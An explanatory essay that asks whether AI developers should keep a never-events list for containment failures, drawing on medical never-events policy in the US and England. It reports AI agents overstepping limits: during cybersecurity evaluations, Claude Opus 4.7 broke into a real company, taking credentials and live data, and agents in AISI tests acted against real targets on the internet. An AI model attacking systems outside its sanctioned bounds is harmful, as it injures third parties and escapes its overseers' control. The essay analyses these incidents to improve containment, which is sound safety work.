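# Should AI labs have a never-events list for containment failures?

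## What is a never event, and what would count as a containment failure?

In medicine, a never event is a type of incident on an agreed list that health authorities consider preventable and respond to in a fixed way each time it occurs. The standard example is surgery on the wrong part of the body. Kenneth Kizer, who led the National Quality Forum, a US health care non-profit, introduced the term in 2001, according to PSNet's *Never Events* (2019), a primer on a US government health website. The Forum published its first list in 2002 under the formal name "serious reportable events", and England's National Health Service (NHS) has had its own list since 2009. In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI systems under test had reached the open internet and acted against real computers, in some cases because of an ordinary configuration mistake. Should AI developers keep a similar list for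 failures of that kind?

On 20 February 1995, a surgeon in Tampa, Florida, amputated the left leg of Willie King, a 51-year-old diabetic who was there to have his diseased right leg removed. The hospital's medical director blamed a breakdown in procedure between the signing of the consent form and the operation, according to *String of Errors Put Florida Hospital on the Critical List* (Los Angeles Times, 1995). *Florida doctor faces hearing over amputation of wrong leg* (Deseret News) reports testimony that the operating-room blackboard, the schedule and the hospital computer all listed the wrong leg, and that staff had already sterilised and draped it when the surgeon, Rolando Sanchez, walked in. The state's lawyer answered that the consent form and the medical history were also in the room, and that Sanchez should have read them.

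The AI case appears in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic was testing its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The fictional target company also happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the model got stuck on the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither firm knew that the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026. OpenAI's models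 received the same false assurance in Irregular's tests, and one exploited a real website, as OpenAI (2026) reported a few days later.

Sanchez and the model were both working from a wrong description of the situation. In each case, someone could have caught the error beforehand with an easy check, by reading a form or trying to load a web page from inside the test machine.

### What a list does

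A never-events list names certain events in advance, clearly enough that nobody needs to argue afterwards about whether one has happened. Any event on the list is presumed to have been preventable. The list also fixes the response, so that a hospital does not decide case by case how seriously to take these events.

The most important feature of a never event is the presumption that it could have been prevented. Investigators of an ordinary accident have to work out whether anything could have stopped it, but after a never event they start from the position that a safeguard was available and look for the reason it was missing or failed. NHS England (2024), the body that runs the English health service, reasoned similarly in a consultation paper that if safeguards really do make an event wholly preventable, its occurrence is strong evidence that someone did not put them in place properly. This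 inference depends on the event being wholly preventable, and the American wording is more cautious ("usually preventable").

Responses to never events vary. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires a root cause analysis, an investigation into what made the immediate error possible. According to PSNet, the Leapfrog Group, a hospital-safety watchdog, recommends that the hospital also disclose the error, apologise to the patient, report the event and waive the costs. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* sets out how staff should identify and investigate an event and manage what follows.

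A list also needs a rule for what triggers the response. It can use a harm threshold, which depends on how much damage was done or risked, or a boundary trigger, which applies once someone crosses a set limit, whether or not damage follows. The American list uses both. A fall in hospital counts only if the patient dies or is seriously injured, but surgery on the wrong site counts regardless of the outcome. In England, an event can qualify without hurting anyone, as long as it could have caused serious harm, according to *Never events*, a study by the country's former Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch.

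For AI, the choice affects which incidents must be reported. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 instances, across 122 test attempts, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to a passage of its report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. A rule that requires actual damage would treat these as near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, while a boundary trigger would make all 19 reportable.

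### Barriers and the hierarchy of controls

A barrier, or control, is anything that stops a hazard from causing harm. Safety engineers rank barriers in a hierarchy of controls, according to how little each depends on people behaving well. NHS England's version has five levels. The table gives a hospital example of each level and a rough analogy for an AI agent under test. The analogies are not part of the NHS scheme.

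| Level, strongest first | In a hospital | Around an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removing air flowmeters from wards, so that nobody can connect an oxygen patient to one | No network route out of the test machine |
| Substitution | Stocking only the weaker strength of a sedative | An offline copy of a software library instead of the live one |
| Engineering | A spinal line that an intravenous syringe does not fit | A firewall that blocks all traffic except to named test machines |
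| Administrative and behavioural | Checklists, second checks, reminders | A prompt saying that there is no internet; a checklist for the engineers |
| General advice | Hand-hygiene campaigns | Asking engineers to take care with test environments |

In England, only safeguards at the top three levels count as a "strong systemic protective barrier", which must be reliable enough to stop the event whatever the individual does.

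The spinal connector is the clearest medical example. For decades the Luer connector was used to join syringes to lines into veins, the stomach and the spine, so a syringe holding a drug meant for a vein could also attach to a spinal line. Some chemotherapy drugs kill when injected into the spine. NHS England's *Transition to NRFit connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) describes a replacement with a different shape, so a doctor who picks up an ordinary intravenous syringe by mistake cannot attach it, even when tired or distracted.

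Some safeguards only remind staff to check. To block pain in a limb, an anaesthetist injects local anaesthetic near a nerve and has to do so on the correct side. A campaign launched in 2011 asked anaesthetists and their assistants to pause and look again at the surgical mark just before the needle goes in. NHS England's *Appendix* to the consultation records that investigators found the campaign had limited effect, partly because practice varied from place to place. By contrast, hospitals in England have reported no case of intravenous chemotherapy going into the spine since 2001. The connector can't explain all of that, since the national alerts recommending it date from 2009 and 2011. It may also help that pharmacies make up the spinal drug in the correct syringe, well away from busy wards.

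In computing, the strongest equivalent is to have no network route. Without one, an agent can't reach the internet, whatever it believes or intends. Telling the agent in a prompt that it has no internet access can only influence its behaviour, so this safeguard is at the same level as the reminder to the anaesthetist. In the Opus 4.7 case, the statement was also false, and it did harm by giving the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the model might have acted differently when it encountered real systems if the prompt had told it that it had internet access.

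One complication is that a barrier can depend on an earlier human step. Syringes for oral medicines now have a connector that doesn't fit any line into a vein, but a nurse must still choose that syringe to draw up the drug, so NHS England classes the whole arrangement as weak. A network barrier also depends on people, because an engineer has to build it and somebody has to confirm that it is there. Everybody had believed that Irregular's environment was sealed.

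### Agents, sandboxes and containment failures

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Monitoring means watching what the agent does, either live or by reading the logs later. It does not close gaps in the sandbox, but it can shorten the time an agent spends outside. OpenAI reported that AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on the fourth day of AISI's tests, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the earliest break-in Anthropic has found dates from January 2026 but was not discovered until August.

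Agents run in three settings. In training, a developer lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts it based on the results. In evaluation, the developer or an outside tester measures what the model can do. In live use, customers give the model tasks. All four break-ins that Anthropic has traced to Irregular's environments happened during evaluation. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, and found nothing else as serious.

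Evaluations carry a particular risk because testers often switch off a model's protections and rely mostly on the sandbox. Public versions of a model come with filters that detect and block misuse such as hacking. If those filters stayed on during a hacking test, a low score might show only that the filters worked, not how capable the underlying model was. A safeguards-off evaluation removes them to measure the model's full capability, so that the developer can decide what protections it needs before release. Such an evaluation does not necessarily remove every safeguard. In the incidents that Anthropic described in July, the models ran without filters or the usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and accepts that testing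 without them is safe only if the containment holds.

A containment failure occurs when an agent reaches, or could reach, systems that its operator meant to keep it out of. This definition is much broader than one limited to break-ins, which would cover only six runs in Anthropic's July review. It also includes every other run in a sandbox with the same misconfiguration, even if the agent never noticed the way out.

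The definition also depends on what the operator intended, which can be vague. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The boundary it intended was the simulated network they had permission to attack. But the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could and could not use the open internet, which AISI names as a possible cause. It is fair to call this a containment failure, but it differs from a flaw in the sandbox, and a list that did not distinguish the two would be hard to apply.

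### Severe, preventable, blameworthy, inexcusable

The phrase "never event" makes it easy to treat four separate judgements as one. *Clarifying "never events" and introducing "always events"* (Lembitz and Clarke, 2009) reports that Kizer deliberately chose the word "never" for its extra psychological charge.

*Severe* describes how bad the outcome was, or could have been. People often take never events to be the worst things that happen in hospitals, yet many of them cause no serious lasting harm, according to NHS England's *Never Events framework*, a summary of the consultation's findings. Severe harm can also occur when nobody has made a mistake. A patient may bleed dangerously after an operation despite impeccable technique, to take an example from the review *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*

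An event is *preventable* if a safeguard that would have stopped it existed or should have existed, so the word is a claim about the system. The American Medical Association took this view of the Tampa hospital, saying that human errors are inevitable and that systems should make this sort of mistake "virtually impossible".

The fact that an event was preventable does not make a person or an organisation *blameworthy*. A surgeon who testified for Sanchez said that probably 90 per cent of Florida surgeons would have made the same mistake, but agreed under questioning that Sanchez had had the last clear chance to check before he cut. Deseret News' *M.D. who cut off wrong foot is fined, suspended* (1995) reported that the medical board fined and suspended Sanchez, although government investigators found that procedural problems at the hospital had contributed. According to CNN's *Surgeon fined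 $3,000 for amputating patient's wrong leg*, an Austrian court convicted another surgeon of grossly negligent bodily harm for the same kind of event, but in that case the surgeon had personally marked the wrong leg after an inadequate look at the records. Identical entries on a list can therefore involve quite different conduct. Hospitals that follow a "just culture" try to respect that difference by treating honest error as a fault to learn from while still holding people to account for recklessness.

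Calling an event *inexcusable* goes further, because it rules out any explanation in advance. *Tackling some of the NHS patient safety problems in 2025*, an article in the *British Journal of Nursing*, comes close to this with the phrase "indefensible lapses of care", and argues that human fallibility becomes a weak excuse when the same events keep recurring. NHS England interprets recurrence differently. Where the only barrier is a checklist, some events will happen even though staff did everything asked of them, and the label then wrongly implies that they did not. NHS England's interpretation is better where barriers are weak, but the nursing article has a point where an organisation left out a strong barrier that was available.

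The Opus 4.7 case raises the same questions of harm, preventability and blame. The harm was real, though far from catastrophic. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, which is a much weaker claim than "wholly preventable". Blame is harder to assign because the cause was a misunderstanding between two firms. Anthropic chose to approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, in keeping with the engineering practice of blameless postmortems. It is debatable whether a first failure of this kind was excusable, but a second would be much harder to excuse now that the firms involved have published accounts of the first.

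A never-events list requires only the judgement about preventability, though in practice the other three judgements tend to accompany it. For AI, the first question is therefore which containment failures, if any, developers and regulators should presume to have been preventable. Even if there are some, whether listing them would make them rarer or better understood is a separate question.

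## How did medicine decide which events belong on the list?

Kenneth Kizer, who introduced the term "never event" in 2001, meant "never" literally for only some events. Wachter (2011), a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, quotes his explanation. For wrong-site surgery, "never really means never", because nobody should take off the right leg when the left one is diseased. A mother may occasionally die in childbirth although "everything was done right", but such deaths had become so rare that Kizer thought hospitals should investigate every one. The list has therefore always included both mistakes that a hospital can avoid and outcomes that are merely unusual enough to need explaining. Many later arguments about the list have been about those unusual outcomes.

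### The American list

The idea grew out of *To Err Is Human*, an Institute of Medicine report on medical errors, which called for states to require hospitals to report the most serious ones. The National Quality Forum drew up its list so that all states would collect reports on the same events. According to a trade-press article, *State systems for ‘serious reportable events’ will require reporting, analysis* (2001), the Forum dropped the name "never events" because it sounded too harsh and allowed no flexibility, though Wachter points out that everyone else kept using it.

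Some doctors objected before the list was published. The head of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation worried that handling the reports would take a bureaucracy and that compulsory reporting might make staff less candid. A hospital medical director in California thought the list duplicated the Joint Commission's existing system for "sentinel events". But at the time, only five incidents automatically qualified for the Commission's list, compared with 27 on the Forum's. Wachter defends keeping the list short. Pennsylvania and the UK had asked hospitals to report every error, and he thinks the results did not justify the expense.

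The Forum has revised the list three times.

| List | Events | Categories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 27 | 6 | First list: surgical, device, patient protection, care management, environmental and criminal events |
| 2006 | 28 | 6 | Insemination with the wrong donor sperm or egg added |
| 2011 | 29 | 7 | Four events added, three retired; new category for radiology |
| 2025 (published January 2026) | 28 | 4 | Five events added; others merged or dropped |

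For the 2011 revision, a committee of 20 considered the 28 existing events and 12 proposals. The National Quality Forum's *Serious Reportable Events In Healthcare* (2011) explains why the committee retired three events. Broader entries now covered two of them. Dangerously low blood sugar, for instance, came under medication errors. The committee retired the third, death or disability from spinal manipulation, because it singled out one group of practitioners and had more to do with individual behaviour than with a facility's safety systems.

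The latest revision began in 2023. Three expert panels reviewed more than 70 candidates, according to the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026). The panels combined surgery on the wrong site, surgery on the wrong patient and the wrong operation into a single entry, and moved electric shocks and abductions into other entries. The additions include radiotherapy errors and failure to notice that a patient is deteriorating. Adding or removing an event required enough votes, and an existing event stayed if the vote was inconclusive, as happened with sexual assault. From January 2027 the Joint Commission will use the list's 28 events, plus three about violence against staff, for the hospitals it accredits in the United States and abroad.

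### What the American criteria keep out

The original criteria required an event to be unambiguous, usually preventable and serious. The event also had to be adverse, a sign of a problem in the facility's safety systems, or important for public credibility or accountability. These last three conditions are broad and exclude very little, so the first three mostly determine which events belong on the list.

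*Unambiguous* means clearly defined and easily identified. In 2011 this criterion ruled out injuries caused by staff impaired by drink or drugs. The committee agreed that the problem mattered, but saw no objective way for a hospital to verify impairment or to decide at what point to declare it. It also left out the use of sedating drugs as restraints because it could not define such events well enough, but the 2025 list includes them.

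An event is *serious* if it can result in death, disability, or the loss of a body part or function, or if it requires major treatment. For suicide attempts, the 2011 committee at first deleted the requirement of serious injury, then restored it because it feared hospitals would have to report spurious cases. The 2025 list does not include the requirement.

*Preventable* is the hardest of the three to apply. The National Quality Forum defined a preventable event as one that a hospital could have anticipated and prepared for, but that happens because of an error or other system failure. Events only had to be "usually preventable", which became "largely preventable" in 2011, so an event could be listed even if some cases could not be prevented. The committee wrote some of the exceptions into the definitions. For example, an air bubble in a blood vessel counts if it kills or seriously injures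 a patient, except during certain brain operations in which surgeons keep the patient's head above the heart and cannot fully remove the risk. The committee kept severe pressure ulcers on the list even though it accepted that some are unavoidable.

Wachter objects to such entries. He estimates that hospitals could prevent no more than half of some listed events, and he thinks it unfair to penalise a hospital that did everything right. He favours a 2009 proposal by Pronovost and Colantuoni. An almost fully preventable event would be reported whenever it occurred. For a partly preventable event, reviewers would first check the patient's records to see whether staff had given the recommended care. This would be fairer but less simple than a plain list, because someone would have to judge the quality of care before knowing whether a partly preventable event counted.

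The criteria also require that a facility's policies and procedures significantly influence the risk, which helps explain why the first list included four criminal events. A hospital cannot rule out an assault, but it can control who enters its wards. But the experts behind the 2025 list removed physical assault and the impersonation of a clinician, partly because these events did not clearly meet the preventability criterion and partly because the police and regulators already investigate them.

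The 2025 criteria are shorter. An event must be serious, largely preventable, and clearly tied to a patient's encounter with a health service. Detailed guidance on each event has replaced "unambiguous" as a formal criterion. An event is largely preventable if staff could probably have avoided it by using existing means and following accepted standards of care. Reviewers do not have to be certain of this before they report, according to the National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

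### England's lists and its stricter definition

England's National Patient Safety Agency published a list of eight events in 2009. After consulting the health service, patients and the public, the government expanded it to 25 in 2011, under the headings of surgery, medication, mental health, general healthcare and maternity. The Department of Health's *The never events policy framework* (2012) kept those 25 and gave four criteria:

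- the incident caused severe harm or death, or could have done;
- it had happened before and was a known source of risk;
- existing national guidance would have prevented it if staff had followed it;
- staff could easily identify, define and measure it.

The second criterion, which has no direct American equivalent, kept unprecedented accidents off the English list, however bad they were. The third made preventability easier to check, because every entry came with the guidance that hospitals should have followed, but the quality of that guidance varied a great deal. For example, avoiding air bubbles introduced through a drip is part of basic clinical training, so the Department had few national alerts to cite and referred readers to nursing and dialysis textbooks.

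NHS England adopted a much stricter definition of never events when it revised the list in 2015, and kept it in the 2018 revision. The 2012 framework had called them "largely preventable". The newer definition calls them "wholly preventable" because national guidance or safety recommendations provide "strong systemic protective barriers", which every provider should have put in place. Guidance found only in a textbook would no longer be enough to qualify an event for the list.

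The English test differs from the American one. An American reviewer asks whether staff departed from accepted standards of care, which can include checklists and a pause before the first incision. Under the English definition, a checklist is too weak a barrier to count. Applied strictly, that definition would remove many of the best-known never events from the list, which is one reason NHS England is replacing it.

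### Must somebody have been hurt?

The two countries' rules on harm were initially more alike than their criteria suggest. England's 2012 criteria accepted potential harm, but 19 of the 25 event definitions required death or severe harm. The six exceptions were wrong-site surgery, wrong implants, retained objects, chemotherapy by the wrong route, daily methotrexate for patients without cancer, and the escape of a prisoner from a secure mental health unit. England's later rule requires only the potential for serious harm.

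The Americans still decide event by event whether harm is required. In the 2025 list, 19 of the 28 events use a harm threshold. They have "patient harm" in their names and count only if the harm was serious. The other nine, including wrong-site surgery and retained objects, use a boundary trigger and count "regardless of the outcome". The National Quality Forum justifies the boundary triggers by arguing that any such event reveals a weakness that accepted standards of care can prevent and that could lead to serious harm.

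The two countries also treat near misses differently. England's 2012 framework had a separate class of "prevented never events", in which staff averted severe harm by some means other than the prescribed safeguard, such as quickly giving an antidote after an opioid overdose. Hospitals had to investigate these incidents as thoroughly as never events, but the national count excluded them. If the prescribed safeguard itself caught the error, there was no incident to report. The American guidance asks hospitals to report near misses as full events for its nine boundary-trigger events.

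### Three events under both tests

The table applies the American guidance of 2026 and the English rules to wrong-site surgery, retained objects and medicines given by the wrong route.

| Incident | United States | England (2012 rules unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon cuts into the wrong knee, notices and stops | Counts | Counts |
| Dentist removes the wrong tooth | Counts | Excluded since April 2021 |
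| Swab left inside a patient who has no symptoms | Counts | Counts |
| Broken instrument tip knowingly left inside because removal is riskier | Counts | Excluded, if staff record it and tell the patient |
| Chemotherapy given by the wrong route, no serious harm | Does not count | Counts |
| Epidural drug given into a vein, no serious harm | Does not count | Does not count |

The American definition of wrong-site surgery compares the operation with the patient's correctly documented consent, so in Willie King's case it would not matter that the blackboard and the schedule listed the wrong leg. The early wording, reprinted in *Serious Reportable Events* (2005), referred to the wrong "body part". The Forum changed this to "site" in 2011 to cover a wider range of errors.

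Both countries also had to decide when an operation begins. In the American rules it begins with the incision, the puncture or the insertion of an instrument, so a surgical mark on the wrong leg does not count if someone corrects it before then. That is in tension with the instruction to report near misses. In England, the event counts once the operation has started, even if a colleague stops the surgeon after one small cut. The Department of Health reasoned that staff could not have carried out the required checks properly, and that the patient still needed the correct operation.

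For retained objects, the difficulty is defining when an operation ends. Surgical teams count swabs and instruments before they finish, and a rule that applied too early would penalise them for finding a missing one. In 2011 the Forum defined the end as the point when the patient had left the operating room. The 2026 guidance applies as soon as the skin is closed, even if the patient is still on the table. However, its definition of surgery treats the operation as unfinished until the team has resolved any discrepancy in the count. If a team finds a swab on an X-ray after closing the wound, it could reasonably read the guidance as either including or excluding the event.

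The Forum has also changed its position on objects that surgeons leave behind on purpose. In 2011 it excluded broken screws that would be more dangerous to remove than to leave, and England had a similar exception. The 2026 guidance includes such cases. The surgeon's decision may be sound, but the object was never meant to stay there, and a hospital can still learn from the breakage.

The American list has no separate entry for medicines given by the wrong route. They come under medication errors, which count only if the patient suffers serious harm, so a hospital could inject a drug into the wrong place and have nothing to report if the patient was not badly hurt. In 2012 England had three separate entries. Chemotherapy given by the wrong route always counted, while oral medicine or an epidural drug given into a vein counted only after death or severe harm. The Department of Health intended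 to broaden the epidural entry to cover mix-ups between spinal and intravenous drugs in either direction, but only once the deadlines had passed for hospitals to adopt safer spinal devices as a barrier to these mistakes.

### How England settled disputes

In 2018 the Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, argued in a report that the barriers against some never events were weaker than people had thought. NHS England responded by holding focus groups with the medical royal colleges and other professional bodies to review the events one at a time, starting with the most frequent.

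Removal of the wrong tooth, which had counted as wrong-site surgery, was one of the first events taken off the list. The number and position of teeth often vary between patients because of earlier dental work or anatomy, so a dentist can miscount even when trying to follow the plan. The dental and surgical bodies in the review concluded that the available barriers could not prevent the error in every case, and NHS England excluded it from April 2021. Dentists must still report it as an ordinary patient safety incident. NHS England had already excluded wrong-site dental injections in 2019 for the same reason.

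This applied the definition consistently, but it means that the weaker the safeguards against an event, the stronger the case for taking it off the list, even though patients may need the attention most where safeguards are weak. The exclusion makes sense if the label is mainly meant to identify organisations that failed to use a reliable barrier, but less sense if it is meant to show where better barriers are needed. The American guidance is meant to expose weaknesses of that kind, and it gives the wrong tooth as an example of wrong-site surgery.

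NHS England suspended the entry for "undetected oesophageal intubation" on 31 January 2018, the day before the new list took effect. In these cases, a breathing tube goes into the gullet instead of the windpipe and nobody notices. NHS England called the suspension temporary, pending clarification of the entry, and told hospitals not to report such cases as never events in the meantime.

Under the 2012 framework, disputes over single incidents were left to the hospital and the local body that paid for its services, which had to agree whether the incident matched a definition. The Department of Health refused to arbitrate, and warned that two parties who needed a mediator had missed the point of the policy. It also found it "difficult to imagine" that a listed event could turn out not to have been preventable. Yet it advised the parties not to classify a death from bleeding after a planned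 caesarean as a never event if an investigation showed that the circumstances had been completely unanticipated or unpreventable. That case closely resembles Kizer's original example of a death in childbirth, and it shows how hard it is to presume that every listed event was preventable without allowing exceptions.

The Department ended one source of confusion in its 2012 framework by telling hospitals and their funders, who had been adding never events of their own, to use the term only for events on the national list. But PSNet notes that countries differ in the events they include, the definitions they use and even the terminology, which prevents them from comparing results.

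## Did listing events make them rarer?

Hospitals in England reported 416 incidents as never events between April 2025 and March 2026, and 403 of them met the definition, according to provisional figures from NHS England. NHS England (2013) counted 290 for 2012/13. The raw total has risen, but the list, the definitions and the reporting system have all changed since then. One type of event has almost disappeared, which the totals don't show.

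### England's counts by type

The table covers selected years, each running from April to March. The figures for 2018/19, 2020/21 and 2022/23 are final and come from NHS England's reports for those years. The figures for 2023/24 and 2025/26 are provisional. Those for 2023/24 come from NHS England's *Provisional publication of Never Events reported as occurring between 1 April 2023* (2024).

| Type of event | 2018/19 | 2020/21 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2025/26 |
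|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-site surgery | 233 | 150 | 178 | 179 | 166 |
| Object left inside a patient | 109 | 89 | 100 | 81 | 121 |
| Wrong implant | 71 | 31 | 43 | 37 | 50 |
| Misplaced feeding tube | 26 | 32 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Medicine given by the wrong route | 10 | 24 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| Oxygen patient connected to air | 51 | 30 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| All other types | 38 | 27 | 23 | 28 | 32 |
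| **Total** | **538** | **383** | **401** | **370** | **403** |

Three types of surgical event make up 84 per cent of the latest total. In 2012/13, surgery accounted for 255 of the 290 events, or 88 per cent, so the mix has barely changed in 13 years.

Few of these events resemble the amputation of Willie King's left leg. The 166 cases of wrong-site surgery in 2025/26 include 38 anaesthetic nerve blocks, 30 injections, 22 skin lesions and 17 procedures meant for another patient. The objects most often left inside patients were vaginal swabs (32), guidewires (26), and surgical instruments or pieces of them (22).

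### Why the totals are hard to compare

The early totals span the 2011 expansion of the list and come from two reporting systems. For 2011/12, regional health authorities recorded 326 never events and a national database recorded 163. Newspapers compared the 163 with the 299 that regional authorities recorded the next year, and reported that never events had doubled. Full Fact's *Doubling of NHS 'never events' never happened* explained that the like-for-like count had fallen, from 326 to 299.

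In 2015 NHS England stopped requiring actual harm for an incident to count as a never event. National Health Executive's *Never events in English hospitals reach 1,188 in four years* (2016) gives 306 events for 2014/15 and a provisional 254 for the first nine months of 2015/16. The looser rule could produce this rise in the monthly rate without any change in the safety of care. NHS England also removed several types of event from the list that year, which should have lowered the count, so the totals don't show the net effect.

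Wrong-tooth removals stopped counting as never events in April 2021, which explains much of the later fall in wrong-site surgery. *Wrong tooth extraction* (2019), an analysis of the national data, found that this mistake had not become less frequent between 2015 and 2019 and made up 16 to 24 per cent of wrong-site surgery. If that share held in 2018/19, wrong teeth accounted for between 37 and 56 of that year's 233 cases. Wrong-site surgery fell by 55 cases between 2018/19 and 2022/23, so the exclusion could explain at least two-thirds of the drop and possibly all.

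The figures also count events without adjusting for the number of operations. Hospitals reported 38 never events in April and May 2020, compared with 91 in the same two months of 2018, but they had postponed most planned surgery because of the pandemic, so there were far fewer chances to make a mistake. If the count stayed flat while the number of operations rose, operations would have become safer on average.

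Small changes from year to year mean little, since chance alone would often produce a rise like the one from 370 to 403. Provisional totals also tend to grow. The law firm Nelsons' *407 Never Events Occurred In England Over The Last Year* gives 364 for 2020/21, which became 383 in the final report. Morrish Solicitors' *Provisional summary of Never Events* gives 384 for 2022/23, which became 401.

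The newest figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones. NHS England counted 93 never events from April to June 2026, compared with 102 in the same months of 2025. But hospitals can now file reports in a newer system, so NHS England combined reports from the old and new systems and removed duplicates. The old system alone had 64 valid reports for the quarter. Counting only those would show a fall of more than a third, much of it due to where staff filed their reports.

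### Where events did become rarer

Comparing types of event is more informative than tracking the total. In NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*, the events that became rarer were those with stronger controls (elimination, substitution or engineering). Events with weaker controls stayed about as common, and NHS England concluded that listing these events "does not drive down their frequency".

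The annual reports show the same pattern. The next table lists five events and the main safeguard that NHS England identified for each in its consultation appendix.

| Event | Main safeguard | Level of control | 2018/19 | 2020/21 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen patient connected to air | Removing air flowmeters | Elimination | 51 | 30 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Strong sedative picked by mistake | Stocking one strength only | Substitution | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
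| Curtain or shower rail fails to collapse | Rails that give way under weight | Engineering | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nerve block on the wrong site | Pausing to check the mark | Administrative | 35 | 31 | 41 | 34 | 38 |
| Guidewire left inside a patient | Counts and checklists | Administrative | 25 | 27 | 25 | 23 | 26 |

The flowmeter case is the clearest. Hospital beds often have piped oxygen and piped air side by side, with similar-looking flowmeters, so a nurse in a hurry can connect a breathless patient to ordinary air. A national alert told hospitals to buy equipment that doesn't need an air flowmeter, throw away nearly all their air flowmeters and cap the unused air outlets.

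Midazolam, a sedative, comes in a high and a low strength. Since 2008, national advice has been to keep the high strength out of areas where doctors sedate patients lightly, so that staff there don't pick it up by mistake. Some emergency departments need both strengths but have to choose which one to keep in stock.

Efforts to prevent wrong-site nerve blocks have relied only on reminders. In 2022, a new version of the pause-and-check campaign added a physical step, in which an assistant hands over the equipment at the pause. NHS England still classes this as a behavioural control, and the number of wrong-site blocks has not clearly changed since.

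Guidewires are a more awkward case, because a better safeguard exists. A doctor uses the wire to steer a tube into a large vein and should then pull it out. A product called WireSafe keeps the stitch and dressings needed to finish the job in a box that the used guidewire unlocks, so it is almost impossible to complete the procedure with the wire still in the patient. NHS England has not decided whether it can or should make hospitals use it. Leaving a guidewire in a patient remains on the list and happens about 25 times a year.

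NHS England's finding is persuasive but rests on a small number of events. Among the types with more than 20 cases in 2018/19, only flowmeter errors have fallen by more than half. The numbers for sedatives and curtain rails are too small to conclude much from. For some other events, such as scalds and falls from windows, NHS England inferred from the rarity of cases that the controls work. That is reasonable, but figures from before the controls existed would make the inference stronger.

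Wrong hip implants are an exception. They fell from 26 in 2018/19 to 4 in 2025/26, although the safeguards against them are administrative. The National Joint Registry, which records joint replacements, had made its automated warning about mismatched parts clearer, which may have helped. But the registry also covers knees, and wrong knee implants rose from 13 to 14.

Hospitals also don't always put strong controls in place. Patients who take methotrexate for arthritis need it once a week, and a daily dose can kill. Electronic prescribing can block a daily prescription, so NHS England counts it as an engineering control. But only about half of the hospital trusts with electronic systems had properly set them up to prevent the error, and around one in ten had no protection.

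Several of the strongest controls are older than the list. The order to remove concentrated potassium from ordinary wards dates from 2002, and the advice on midazolam from 2008. The list began in 2009, so it cannot be why hospitals first adopted these measures. The first national alert on flowmeters came in 2016, two years before flowmeter errors joined the list. Errors were already falling when a second alert in 2021 called for the flowmeters to be removed. There were 30 cases in the year before that alert and a provisional 13 in the year it came out, according to figures the charity Patient Safety Learning reproduced in *Provisional publication of Never Events reported as occurring between 1 April 2021*.

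Still, the list may have helped hospitals act on the alerts. Some participants in NHS England's focus groups said they had used it to press for equipment funding. If that happened with flowmeters, listing contributed to the fall by speeding up the engineering, but the counts cannot separate the effect of listing from that of the engineering.

### When Medicare stopped paying

The United States tried a financial incentive. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a fixed price for each stay, based on the diagnosis and treatment. A complication can move the stay into a higher-paying category, so a hospital could earn more after harming a patient. Since October 2008, Medicare has disregarded certain complications when setting the price, unless the patient already had them on arrival. The hospital still receives the ordinary payment for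 the stay.

Medicare calls these complications "hospital-acquired conditions". To qualify, a condition had to be costly or common, lead to a higher payment, and be reasonably preventable by following evidence-based guidelines. Objects left in patients, air bubbles in the blood, incompatible blood, severe pressure ulcers and injuries from falls appeared on both Medicare's list and the National Quality Forum's. Medicare's list also included infections from catheters and blood clots after joint replacements, which had no separate entries on the Forum's list. Medicare did not list wrong-site surgery as a hospital-acquired condition, but decided separately in 2009 not to cover such operations at all.

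The sums at stake were small. McNair, Luft and Bindman (2009), in *Medicare's Policy Not To Pay For Treating Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, applied the rule to Californian hospital records from 2006. It would have changed the payment in only about 3 per cent of cases with a listed condition, because most of the patients had other complications that already put them in the higher price category.

### What happened to infections, falls and pressure ulcers

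*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee and colleagues, 2012) examined whether infection rates changed after the rule took effect, using reports from 398 hospitals or health systems to a national infection surveillance network. The study tracked two types of infection on Medicare's list: bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins, and urinary infections from bladder catheters. It compared them with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which was not on the list.

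Rates of all three infections had been falling for years before October 2008, and the rule made no detectable difference. The change, expressed as a ratio where 1 means the rule had no effect, was 1.00 for bloodstream infections, 1.03 for urinary infections and 0.99 for pneumonia. None differed significantly from 1. The result was the same in states that did not require hospitals to report infections.

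*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters and colleagues, 2015) reached a different conclusion. It compared trends in four conditions before and after the rule, using a nursing quality database that covered 1,381 hospitals from July 2006 to December 2010.

| Condition | Ratio (1 = no change in trend) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
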